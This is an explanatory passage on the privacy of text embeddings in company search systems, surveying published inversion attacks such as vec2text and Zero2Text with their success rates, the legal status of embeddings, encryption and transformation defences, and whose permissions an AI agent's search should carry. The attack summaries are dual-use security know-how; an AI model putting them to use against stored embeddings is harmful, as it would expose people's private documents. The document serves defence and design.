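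An attacker who can use the same encoder can also check guesses. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, write the attacker's task as

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen embedding, φ is the encoder and x̂ is the text whose embedding comes closest to e. If the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can be practically certain that the guess is right, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. Trying every text is impossible, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10¹⁴⁴ combinations. The methods below differ mainly in how they find good guesses.

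To recover text from stored embeddings, an attacker usually also needs either access to the encoder or other texts paired with the embeddings that the same encoder produced for them. Many companies use commercial encoders, which anyone with an account can query, and each query produces such a pair. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million 70-token passages cost $35 at 2023 prices.

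### What counts as recovery

Suppose the HR memo contains the sentence "Dana receives a bonus of 4,000 euros in March". The table scores two imperfect reconstructions of it.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | ROUGE-L | Reveals the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana receives a bonus of 9,000 euros in March | No | 89 | 89 | No |
| In March Dana will get 4,000 euros extra | No | 59 | 35 | Yes |

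Word overlap combines the share of reconstructed words that occur in the original with the share of original words that the attacker recovered. ROUGE-L is similar but counts only the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

The first reconstruction scores far better on both measures but gets Dana's bonus wrong, while the second reveals it with a ROUGE-L of 35. Most inversion studies report exact matches and overlap because they are easy to compute. Few count the facts that leaked, which is what a company most needs to know.

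### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. Their method didn't recover word order, so an attacker might learn that a text contained "bonus", "Dana" and "March" but not how they were connected. They also found that embeddings can reveal sensitive attributes of a text that are unrelated to the encoder's task.

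Li, Xu and Song (2023) introduced the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), which trains a language model to write a whole sentence from an embedding, in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the same encoders, including Sentence-T5 and MPNet, in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*. The test sentences were short, averaging about 12 words in a collection of chats and 18 in one from Wikipedia. Their results for GEIA were within 1% to 2% of the originals. They note that earlier word-recovery methods mostly found words with little meaning of their own, whereas GEIA wrote coherent sentences.

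Those sentences tended to resemble the originals rather than match them exactly. When Morris and colleagues tried this kind of attack on GTR-base with 32-token passages, it recovered no passage exactly and had a word overlap of 47. A method that only listed words scored slightly higher, at 51.

### Guess, compare and correct

Vec2text, a method developed by Morris and colleagues, made it possible to recover the exact text from an embedding. One model writes a first guess from the stolen embedding. The encoder embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the new embedding and the stolen one to correct the text. The corrected text then becomes the next guess.

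In one example, the original sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its similarity to the target embedding was 0.85. The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 and the right year, but still the wrong day and town. The fourth matched the original sentence exactly. A guess with a very high similarity can therefore still have a date or an amount wrong, although an attacker who keeps correcting it can see whether the match has become perfect.

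Most of the exact recoveries depend on feedback from the encoder. In a comparison on 32-token texts, a version with feedback recovered 52.0% exactly, and a version trained without it recovered 4.2%. The table of Morris and colleagues' best results shows that a more thorough search raised the exact matches further. The ada-002 model was OpenAI's encoder at the time.

| Encoder | Texts | Length in tokens | Exact matches | Word overlap (F1) |
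|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base | Hospital notes | 32 | 26.0% | 81 |

The hospital notes matter most for privacy. They came from MIMIC-III, a research collection without real names, to which other researchers had added fake ones. Vec2text recovered the full name in 89% of cases, more than three times the share of notes it recovered exactly, so exact matching alone would have badly understated the leak. Vec2text garbled some of the other names, turning "Arntson" into "Arpson", for example.

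Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) checked these results in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, using the attack models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered the exact text of 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, both very close to the original figures.

For 32-token web passages, Seputis and colleagues recovered only 4.8%, compared with the original 60.9%. Morris and colleagues never released the model they had trained for that length, so the replication had to use one trained for texts of up to 128 tokens. The result shows that an attack model can do badly on lengths it isn't suited to, but it is little evidence of whether the original figure was right. Seputis and colleagues did not train new models, so their study also doesn't show whether another team could train one that works equally well.

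Vec2text also recovered some leaked passwords from their embeddings, even though passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture. The ada-002 attack model recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, while the GTR-base model recovered none. A password pasted into a chat message or a help page could therefore be recovered from the index, though the chance for any one password is modest.

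### Current commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to text-embedding-3-small, one of OpenAI's two current text encoders, and to Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each. Each example was 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. The table gives the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

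| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health texts were prompts that people might give an assistant, not patient records. Many may have followed common patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete without much help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the embedding, so it is unknown how much these patterns helped. They also did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details were recovered.

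On the other hand, these rates are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. For GTR-base, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages, while Morris and colleagues recovered 92.0%. The passages were different, and Elaasar and Lopes trained their attack models on web text instead of Wikipedia, but they also searched far less thoroughly, which may explain much of the gap.

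OpenAI's encoder had the most exact matches for every kind of text. It also produces the longest embeddings of the three, but the encoders differ in many other ways, so the length may not be the cause. A company can't assume that replacing an old encoder with a newer one makes its embeddings harder to invert.

An organised criminal or a competitor could afford this attack. Training the models for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs. An attacker needs to train them only once per encoder and can then use them on any number of stolen embeddings.

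### Attacks with little or no training

Vec2text normally learns from millions of texts paired with their embeddings, which are easy to obtain for a public encoder but not for a private one. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, by Huang, Tsai and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't need to query the encoder. The attacker uses a small set of leaked pairs to train a substitute for the encoder, then attacks the substitute. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, this method reached a ROUGE-L of 22 on one collection with OpenAI embeddings, compared with 14 for GEIA.

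In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) further reduced the number of pairs needed. They trained a model to write text from the embeddings of their own encoder. They then used matched text to find a linear transformation that converts the victim's embeddings into that encoder's format, which is the only step that depends on the victim.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN achieved a ROUGE-L score between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including two from OpenAI. Its ceiling was 54, the score it reached on its own encoder's embeddings, which needed no conversion. Chen and colleagues emphasise that a single pair is enough for a partly successful attack, but one pair gave a score of only about 10, compared with 7 for random numbers in place of embeddings. The leak becomes more serious at around 30 pairs, where the score passed 20.

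ZSinvert, a 2025 method, needs no matched text. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a general-purpose language model writes a rough guess and then revises it, using the encoder to measure how similar each version's embedding is to the stolen one. In tests on several encoders, the method recovered key information about what the texts meant.

In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) also start from the stolen embedding alone. They have a language model propose the text one token at a time, send only some of the proposals to the victim's encoder, and use the results to estimate how it would score the rest. They tested the attack on four encoders with 200 general web texts and 200 medical texts, reconstructing up to 32 tokens. ROUGE-L ranged from 17 to 26, with the highest scores on OpenAI's encoders.

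Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text's ROUGE-L score on one of OpenAI's encoders is 1.8 times that of the best earlier method. However, they allowed the earlier methods only 1,000 matched text-embedding pairs, from a different kind of text. Vec2text needs far more, so the comparison shows how the methods perform when data is scarce. It does not show that Zero2Text is the stronger attack on a popular encoder, for which an attacker can make as many pairs as they like.

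In one of their low-scoring examples, the original text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, heating and ventilation. The reconstruction named BACnet and building automation, omitted heating and ventilation, and added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry. Someone who stole the HR memo's embeddings might learn what the memo is about but could not rely on the details.

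Zero2Text sent the encoder an average of 2,180 short queries for each text, totalling about 13,900 tokens. At the 2023 price used in Morris and colleagues' $35 estimate, attacking 10,000 embeddings would cost about $14 in encoder fees, plus the cost of the attacker's own computing.

| Method | Must the attacker query the encoder? | Matched text needed |
|---|---|---|
| GEIA | Yes, to make pairs | About 100,000 pairs |
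| Vec2text | Yes, to make pairs and check guesses | Millions of pairs |
| Huang and colleagues' method | No | Several thousand leaked pairs |
| ALGEN | No, if pairs have leaked | Up to 1,000 pairs |
| ZSinvert | Yes | None |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None |

### Would this work on a company's index?

Chunks are usually longer than the texts in these experiments. Exact recovery from ada-002 fell from 60.9% to 8.0% as passages grew from 32 to 81 tokens, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a whole page word for word. But vec2text still found roughly 68 of the 81 tokens in the longer passages (a word overlap of 84), which would probably be enough to understand most of a paragraph.

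The evidence is weaker for longer chunks. On collections averaging 125 to 128 tokens, Morris and colleagues reported overlaps between 52 and 65. Seputis and colleagues repeated four of these tests and got between 36 and 44. At that level, many of the matching words are probably common ones, such as "the" and "of". Morris and colleagues did not test text longer than 128 tokens, although popular encoders accept thousands.

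Long chunks therefore offer some protection, but a company's index also contains short texts. A chat message, document title or FAQ entry may be no longer than the sentences that Elaasar and Lopes recovered. Some systems also store embeddings of users' questions, for example to find similar questions in an answer cache. The question "Can I take sick leave for depression?" is short, uses everyday language and reveals a lot about the person who asked it.

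Unfamiliar subject matter also makes inversion harder for some methods. Chen and colleagues drew ALGEN's matched pairs and its test texts from the same collection. When Kim and colleagues took the pairs from a different collection, ALGEN's ROUGE-L fell to between 14 and 16. Vec2text also scored lower in Seputis and colleagues' tests on several unfamiliar collections than Morris and colleagues had reported.

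This protects against an attacker who knows nothing about the company, but the protection is limited. Vec2text, trained on Wikipedia, recovered 89% of the full names in hospital notes. Zero2Text, which does not train on any particular kind of text, scored about the same on medical texts as on general ones with OpenAI's smaller encoder. An insider may not face unfamiliar text. The engineer in the example company can read 2,000 chunks, so obtaining the full set of embeddings would give the engineer 2,000 matched pairs from the company's own documents, twice as many as ALGEN used.

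A company that trains its own encoder and guards access to it is safer than one that uses a public model, because outsiders can't make text-embedding pairs or check guesses. Keeping the name of a public encoder secret is much less useful. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can work out which of several known encoders a search system uses from which documents it returns for suitable questions, even without scores or ranks. Their attack assumes that the document collection is public, so it would be harder to use on an internal index.

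Many vector databases store each chunk's text beside its embedding, and a company using one should protect the text before it worries about inversion. Inversion matters when the embeddings go somewhere the text does not. Morris and colleagues describe a common case, in which a company sends only embeddings to an outside search service and gets back the ID numbers of the matching documents. Elaasar and Lopes add that embeddings can also appear without the text in caches and in traffic between a company's own programs. Inversion can also matter when a company has encrypted the text column but not the embeddings.

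### Who may read the store and its backups

An embedding should have the same readers as the chunk it came from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods that suit the source text, and Morris and colleagues recommend the same precautions as for raw text. The evidence supports this for short texts. For long chunks it is a cautious but sensible choice, because the company can't take back a copied embedding, and whoever has it can try better attacks as they are developed. In 2020, researchers could recover half to two-thirds of the words in a sentence. By 2023, they could recover most 32-token passages exactly.

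In the example company, this rule affects people who never use the search assistant. An analyst who wants to group documents by topic might ask for a copy of the embedding column. Although the column contains no text, a full copy requires special permission because it includes HR's 1,000 embeddings. Without that permission, the analyst should receive only the embeddings of chunks that he or she is allowed to read, or the finished groups without the embeddings.

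The company should choose its hosting provider, database administrators and anyone who can restore a backup as carefully as it would choose people with access to every indexed document. Developers also tend to copy production data into test systems. Removing the text from such a copy isn't enough to protect the documents if the real embeddings remain. A test system can use embeddings of invented documents instead.

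Elaasar and Lopes warn that a company that keeps only embeddings to reduce the data it holds may still be storing recoverable text. If HR deletes the bonus memo, the company should also delete the memo's embeddings from the index, the caches and any exports. Backups of the embeddings should expire on the same schedule as backups of the memo. Adding noise to embeddings, encrypting them or transforming them can make inversion harder, but each method has drawbacks for search, and the company still has to decide who may have the embeddings.

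### Are embeddings personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they require and the available technology. The information doesn't have to be in words, so a list of numbers can qualify.

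The company that made the embeddings can follow the document ID from an embedding to the HR memo and find Dana's name there. The embedding is therefore very likely to be personal data for the company, whether or not inversion works. An embedding of the canteen menu is not personal data, because the menu isn't about anybody.

An outside search service that receives only embeddings is a harder case, and the experimental results affect whether those embeddings can be considered anonymous. If the texts are short and the encoder is public, names can often be recovered quickly and at little cost, so it would be difficult to argue that the embeddings are anonymous. The argument for anonymity is stronger for long chunks from a private encoder, where the service has no texts paired with their embeddings and can't check its guesses. Even then, a failed reconstruction doesn't prove anonymity. Morris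 and colleagues caution that a poor score for recovering the wording doesn't rule out broader inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings deserve the same protection as raw text, "technically and perhaps legally". Their opinion as computer scientists does not bind a court or regulator, who would look at the particular texts, the encoder and who holds the embeddings. Until a company has legal advice on its own case, it is safer to treat embeddings as having the same legal status as their source text. If Dana asks the company to erase her data, it should also erase the embeddings of chunks about her. If someone steals a backup that contains only embeddings, the company should assess the theft as a possible breach of personal data.

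## Encrypting or transforming the embeddings

A company can protect a backup of its embeddings with ordinary encryption, because nobody searches a backup. The live index is harder to protect, because ordinary encryption doesn't preserve the distances between embeddings. A search provider that can't decrypt the HR memo's embedding can't tell that it is close to a question about bonuses. For the provider to rank the chunks itself, the protected embeddings must still show which ones are similar, and those similarities reveal a good deal about the documents.

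Published designs make different compromises. Some add random noise to the embeddings. Others apply a separate secret transformation to each set of chunks with the same permitted readers. Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) hides exact distances but roughly keeps their order. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the provider calculate similarities without being able to read them, but it takes far more computation.

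### Adding noise

The bonus question has a similarity of 0.96 with the HR memo and 0.80 with the staff FAQ, so noise would have to shift the two scores by a combined 0.16 before the FAQ ranked above the memo. But an index of 10,000 chunks contains many with closer scores, and much less noise is enough to reorder them. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a company that trains a model on embeddings a cloud provider has already protected with noise. Stronger noise makes sentences harder to reconstruct but can make the trained model less accurate.

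In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) measured how much noise a formal privacy guarantee requires. Differential privacy limits how far the published numbers can depend on any one text, and its parameter ε sets the limit. At ε = 1, a fairly strict setting, a given output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely for one text as for another, apart from rare exceptions. That much noise made search useless, with a ranking quality of at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

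In Kurilenko's tests, noisy embeddings matched the search quality of a noise-free design only at ε = 32,768. The permitted ratio is then a number with more than 14,000 digits, which gives no useful privacy guarantee. Someone holding the original embeddings could match at least 99.5% of the noisy ones to their originals. A little noise can still disrupt a particular inversion model, but a company should not rely on it to stop a better one.

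### A secret rotation for each policy

A rotation turns all embeddings by the same angle, so the distances between them stay the same. Suppose HR's secret is a turn of 90°, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The memo's embedding, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (−0.8, 0.6). When an HR employee asks about bonuses, trusted software turns the question's embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). The similarity between the question and the memo is still 0.96.

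Engineering's secret is a 180° turn, which changes (x, y) to (−x, −y), so the engineer's identical question becomes (−0.8, −0.6). The table compares both versions of the question with the memo and with another HR chunk, about parking.

| HR chunk | Original embedding | Stored embedding | Similarity to HR's question | Similarity to the engineer's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus memo | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
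| Parking rules | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The memo is now far from the engineer's question, but the parking rules happen to match the question perfectly. Chance matches like this are common in two dimensions but very rare in hundreds. With 768 numbers per embedding, similarities between randomly rotated policies typically lie within about 0.04 of zero, because the spread is roughly 1/√768, so almost any relevant engineering chunk will rank higher.

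*Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to let organisations search each other's collections. Each organisation has its own secret key. The software transforms a question separately for every organisation that the user is allowed to search, then merges the results. Each of the transformation's three rounds shuffles the embedding's numbers, adds a little noise derived from the key, changes the numbers slightly with a nonlinear function and rotates the result.

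In a test with ten organisations, transforming the embeddings raised the average angle between those of different organisations from 58.33° to 89.90°, or nearly perpendicular. Average ranking quality fell only slightly, from 0.455 to 0.439. Transforming a question added about 0.07 to 0.11 seconds for embeddings of 768 to 1,024 numbers, but more than six seconds for embeddings of 8,192. When one organisation searched another's collection with the wrong key, ranking quality fell from 0.407 to 0.037, about the level of random results.

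Thuillier and colleagues' key-parametrised embeddings use extra coordinates instead. Nouyep and colleagues describe the method as adding an "anchor", a direction that is the same for every chunk under a policy and perpendicular to the anchors of all other policies. If M is the anchor's length and s the original similarity, the similarity within a policy becomes

(s + M²) / (1 + M²)

Between policies, the M² in the numerator disappears, so the score is at most 1 / (1 + M²). Within a policy, the numerator is at least M² − 1, so the score is at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²). Every permitted chunk therefore outranks every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2. With M² = 3, permitted chunks score at least 0.5 and forbidden chunks score at most 0.25.

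With cosine similarity, an anchor of length M divides the differences between permitted chunks' scores by 1 + M². The published code sets M to a billion, which works with the straight-line distance it was written for. With cosine similarity, that value made the differences too small for the computer to represent, and recall fell to 0.02. Setting M to 1,000 kept recall at 0.98 or higher.

### Keeping only the order of distances

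*Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption* (Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) introduced DCPE, which multiplies each embedding by a secret factor and then moves the result a random distance within a fixed limit. A parameter β sets how much error the search must tolerate. If one chunk is closer to the question than another by more than β, it stays closer after encryption.

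The straight-line distance from the bonus question is 0.28 to the HR memo and 0.63 to the staff FAQ. The difference is 0.35, so any β below that is certain to keep the memo ranked above the FAQ. A larger β hides the original position better but changes the order of more results at similar distances.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues proved that the method prevents one form of membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a known item is in the data. They also proved that it resists a common kind of frequency attack, but only for data that follow a normal distribution, and real embeddings may not follow one.

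IronCore Labs' *How It Works* describes a commercial version that also shuffles the order of each embedding's numbers and uses different secrets for each data segment, such as a tenant. The shuffle matters for access control because multiplying an embedding by a secret factor doesn't change its direction, so multiplication by itself would not separate tenants in a cosine search.

Because DCPE roughly preserves all distances, a provider can also compare stored chunks with each other. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* by adding three times as much noise to stored embeddings as to question embeddings. The original guarantee then holds for comparisons with a question but not for comparisons among stored chunks.

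Despite the noise, a provider could probably still see the broad groups of related documents. The noise on a stored embedding is at most 3/8 of β, before scaling. Comparing two distances between stored chunks involves four such errors, or at most 1.5β in total, so any two distances that differ by more than 1.5β keep their order.

### Four properties, one of which holds

Nouyep and colleagues tested Trans-RAG, the anchor method and IronCore Labs' DCPE software, using the developers' own code. They also combined Trans-RAG with anchors. Their three encoders produced embeddings of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. For the access test, they split 3,600 medical documents evenly among nine policies by document type, project and region, and ran 360 queries.

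Each method was assessed for four properties. Isolation means that searches stay inside the right policy. Confidentiality means that the original embeddings can't be recovered. Resistance to forged queries means that an outsider can't construct a working query for a policy. Membership hiding means that the method conceals which embeddings belong to the same policy.

Without protection, every query returned at least one unauthorised chunk, and about 86% of retrieved chunks were unauthorised. The expected figure for a ranking unrelated to policy is eight-ninths, or 89%, so ranking by relevance alone kept out almost no unauthorised chunks. All the transformations cut both rates to zero with every encoder and in all three repetitions. Recall over permitted documents rose from 0.28 to 0.44.

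An ordinary pre-filter also reached 0.44, so a company that only wants to keep engineers out of HR's results gains no accuracy from the transformations. They may be less safe for small policies, because they change the ranking without removing any documents. Each policy in the test had 400 documents and each search returned ten, but if a contractor may read only three chunks, a ten-result search fills the other seven places with chunks the contractor may not read. The software still needs a permission filter or a minimum similarity score.

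None of the methods provided the other three properties. The table gives the range across the three encoders. A "matched pair" is an original embedding and its transformed version. Nouyep and colleagues counted recovery or forgery as successful when at least 80% of the top ten results agreed with those from the genuine embeddings.

| Method | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge queries | Policy membership recovered (1 = perfectly) |
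|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |
| Anchors | 200–300 | 200–300 | 1.00 |
| DCPE | 300–400 | 500–1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG and anchors | 200–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |

Liu, Peng and colleagues argued that recovering an embedding from Trans-RAG without the key would be computationally infeasible. Exact recovery may be infeasible, but a close approximation is enough to reproduce most search results. The curved function adds little protection at the published setting, where it changes a value of 0.5 to 0.4996. When the transformation included noise, recovered embeddings never reproduced the results perfectly, but they passed the 80% mark after about as many pairs as they did without noise.

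Longer embeddings didn't make recovery noticeably harder either. Real embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions. For the encoder whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Longer embeddings did make forging queries harder, except with the anchors method, which uses the same rotation for every policy. An attacker can learn that rotation from documents they are allowed to read and then needs only one pair from the target policy.

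Nouyep and colleagues measured agreement between search results and did not reconstruct any text. An attacker would still have to invert the recovered embeddings to get text, and errors in those embeddings would probably make the text less accurate. The pair counts are approximate because they come from one sample and mostly from steps of 100 pairs.

The provider could find policy membership without any pairs by sorting the stored embeddings into groups, which matched the policies almost perfectly. With unprotected embeddings, the match scored about zero. In the example company, the provider wouldn't learn that a group belongs to HR, but it could count the group's chunks and notice a sudden increase before a round of redundancies. Separate indexes and unencrypted permission labels reveal the same information, so this is a new weakness only for a company that expected the transformation to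 hide policy membership.

### How realistic matched pairs are

An attacker can fairly easily get matched pairs from their own policy. To get them for HR, the engineer would need the text of 200 to 400 HR chunks, which is 20% to 40% of everything HR has indexed, and would have to know which stored embedding belongs to each. Nouyep and colleagues assume that the user gets the pairs by colluding with the database provider. They call this a test of how much protection remains once an attacker has such pairs, rather than a claim that attackers usually have them. Forging queries also requires a way to send a question to the database without going through the trusted server.

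The assumption is therefore well founded for a typical engineer, but much less so for a former HR employee who kept copies of documents and later obtains a stolen index. Storing the 1,000 company-wide chunks again under HR's transformation can also weaken the protection, because every employee knows those texts. Company-wide chunks should have their own transformation.

Kurilenko's results support the pair counts. A single secret rotation failed once the number of known pairs reached about half the embedding's length, or 384 pairs for 768 numbers. Kurilenko's design, Shard, gives each region of similar embeddings a separate secret rotation, so scattered pairs reveal less about any one region. Shard slowed recovery, but there was no number of pairs below which the embeddings were safe.

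Nouyep and colleagues suggest three mitigations, none of which they tested. The trusted server could authenticate each transformed question, so that the database rejects forged ones. The company could change the keys regularly to limit how many pairs an attacker can collect under one key. They suggest using cryptographic search instead where confidentiality matters most.

Authentication is the simplest of these and should stop most forged queries, but it doesn't protect a stolen copy. Changing keys may help less than expected. When Kurilenko changed Shard's keys, an observer with the old and new versions could still match at least 99.96% of the remaining records, because the transformation left some features of each embedding unchanged. An attacker could then apply what they knew about the old version to the new one.

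### Which chunks come back together

Encryption can also hide an embedding well and still leave the search results visible to the provider. If the same two encrypted chunks keep appearing in response to the same questions, they are probably about the same subject. *More Than You Expect!* measures how much a provider can learn from these patterns. The provider in the study sees only the ID numbers of the returned records, not the text, embeddings, questions or scores.

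The researchers let the provider observe 2,000 queries, each returning 100 records, and told it the subject labels of 1% of the records. Their method, SAGE, then predicted the labels of the others.

| Collection | Number of categories | Always guessing the largest category | SAGE | SAGE with DCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
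| MedMCQA, medical questions | 21 | 9.6% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100, images | 100 | 5.3% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

The last column comes from a working DCPE search system with strong noise. On AG News, the noise made the search miss about 23% of the true nearest records but lowered SAGE's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The noise would have given the company worse answers and almost no protection against this kind of observer.

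SAGE also identified the subject of 87.4% of the questions on AG News. For the example company, the questions' subjects could be more sensitive than the documents' subjects, because they could show that employees have started asking about redundancy pay. With only 100 observed queries, SAGE labelled 80.0% of the news records correctly.

The 84.3% comes from the easiest collection, which has four broad categories. A simpler method using the same known labels reached 79.8% there, which means much of the information is easy to extract. When the provider knew only how common each category was, accuracy fell to 66.9% on AG News, and on the medical questions and images SAGE did worse than always guessing the largest category. SAGE does not recover text, and it needs ID numbers that stay the same from one query to the next. Changing them regularly reduced its accuracy in an idealised test, but other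 metadata might still let a provider link the records.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Computing a similarity score takes only multiplication and addition, so the server can do it without seeing the question, the stored embedding or the score. Only someone with the secret key can decrypt the result.

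Ranking is harder because finding the larger of two encrypted scores is not an addition or a multiplication. Some systems approximate the comparison with many multiplications. Others send the encrypted scores to the client, which holds the key, decrypts them and tells the server where to search next.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PRAG*, tested both on 100,000 text samples, using an ordinary server with eight virtual processors. Ranking on the server took 1.29 seconds per search, with 72.45% recall. Ranking with the client's help took 7.91 seconds, with 74.45% recall. Earlier encrypted systems in the same comparison took 166 to 4,107 seconds.

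In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) searched 1.39 billion image embeddings. Their system shortens each embedding, divides the collection into groups and scores only the embeddings in the most promising groups, about 65,000 to 110,000 per query. The fastest setting took 1.8 seconds and found the true nearest image in the top ten for 78% of queries, while the most accurate took 6.1 seconds and found it for 90%. These times exclude network time and the client's decryption.

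An encrypted embedding takes 51 to 102 kilobytes, so the whole collection would need about 71 to 142 terabytes, roughly 25 to 50 times as much as the unencrypted embeddings. During the tests, the prototype kept the database unencrypted on the server and encrypted only the candidates it needed. The reported times exclude this encryption, which would roughly triple them.

Other designs are still far too slow for an assistant. *GoldenRetriever* (2026), which needs no exchange with the client during a search, took 1,051.8 seconds (about 18 minutes) in its main test. A version that ranked the results under encryption took 16,579.9 seconds (about 4.6 hours). Recovering the documents' text took nearly half of GoldenRetriever's time, so faster similarity calculations alone would not make it practical.

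The example company's 10,000 chunks are a much easier case. In one of Isozaki and colleagues' tests, scoring all 16,384 encrypted embeddings took about a third of a second. Scoring every chunk also avoids revealing to the server which ones looked promising. Larger systems have to skip most of the collection, and their requests reveal which groups they open. Isozaki and colleagues could identify 72% of the nearest neighbours of each broad group from these requests. Always requesting the same decoys alongside each group cut this to about 2%. PRAG uses extra requests and regular re-encryption, which reduced the share of index links an observer could recover from 34.7% to 1.1% but made searches 28% slower.

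Homomorphic encryption does not control who may read which documents. PRAG currently assumes one client with one key, so an assistant that holds this key could still decrypt the HR memo for the engineer. *SecureRAG* therefore adds attribute-based encryption, which lets a user decrypt a document only if the user's attributes, such as department, satisfy that document's policy.

Filtering under encryption has the same difficulties as ordinary filtering, but each wasted comparison takes more computation. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) studied encrypted searches restricted by a number, such as a price or date. Checking every candidate's encrypted value was slow. Their alternative, which divides the index in advance and lets the user's software choose the relevant parts, handled at least 100 times as many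 queries per second at a recall of 0.95. The same method would work for restricting searches by department, but they assume that authorised users are honest. To enforce permissions, a trusted server would have to choose the parts, because otherwise an engineer could choose HR's.

### Choosing by threat

The right protection depends on whom the company is worried about. The table assumes that trusted software checks each user's identity and holds the keys.

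| Protection | A colleague searching without permission | A thief with a copy of the embeddings | A provider watching searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | Little, unless it ruins the search | Little |
| Rotations or anchors for each policy | Good, if the policy has enough chunks | Some, until the thief has a few hundred matched pairs | Hides the question's wording, but not which chunks come back together |
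| DCPE with separate keys for each policy | Good, if the policy has enough chunks | Some, until the thief has a few hundred matched pairs | Hides the question's wording, but not which chunks come back together |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | None without separate access control | Strong, while the key stays secret | Hides questions and scores, but can reveal which groups or chunks the client requests |

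To keep a colleague from seeing restricted documents, an ordinary permission filter works as well as any of these methods and is much easier to check. Transformations and DCPE make sense as extra protection when a company has to send embeddings to an outside search service. They make a stolen copy harder to use but don't justify treating it as harmless.

A company that doesn't trust the provider at all may be able to run the search itself. If each embedding has 1,536 numbers of four bytes each, 10,000 embeddings take up about 61 megabytes, and ten million take up about 61 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. The company can store the index with the provider under ordinary encryption, then decrypt it on a machine it controls and search it there at full speed, so the provider sees neither the questions nor the results.

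## Deciding whose permissions an agent's search carries

Using a permission filter requires deciding whose permissions to apply. This was simple when the engineer typed a question and read the answer alone. It is harder with an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as search. The agent has its own account, and the people involved include its builder, the person asking it for help, and possibly others who read the result.

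Suppose an HR employee builds an agent that answers questions about staff policy and adds it to a group chat. An engineer asks it about bonuses, and a colleague from HR is also in the chat. The table compares four choices for whose permissions the agent's search carries.

| The agent searches with | Chunks it can reach | Of these, forbidden to the engineer | Of these, forbidden to at least one of the two |
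|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service account | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| The rights of the HR employee who built it | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The engineer's rights | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The rights that both readers share | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The builder and the engineer can each access 2,000 chunks, but not the same ones. An agent that searches with the builder's rights can show the HR memo to the engineer, and one that searches with the engineer's rights can show engineering documents to the HR colleague. The builder's rights also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the builder moves to engineering, an agent using those rights loses access to HR's documents and gains access to engineering's.

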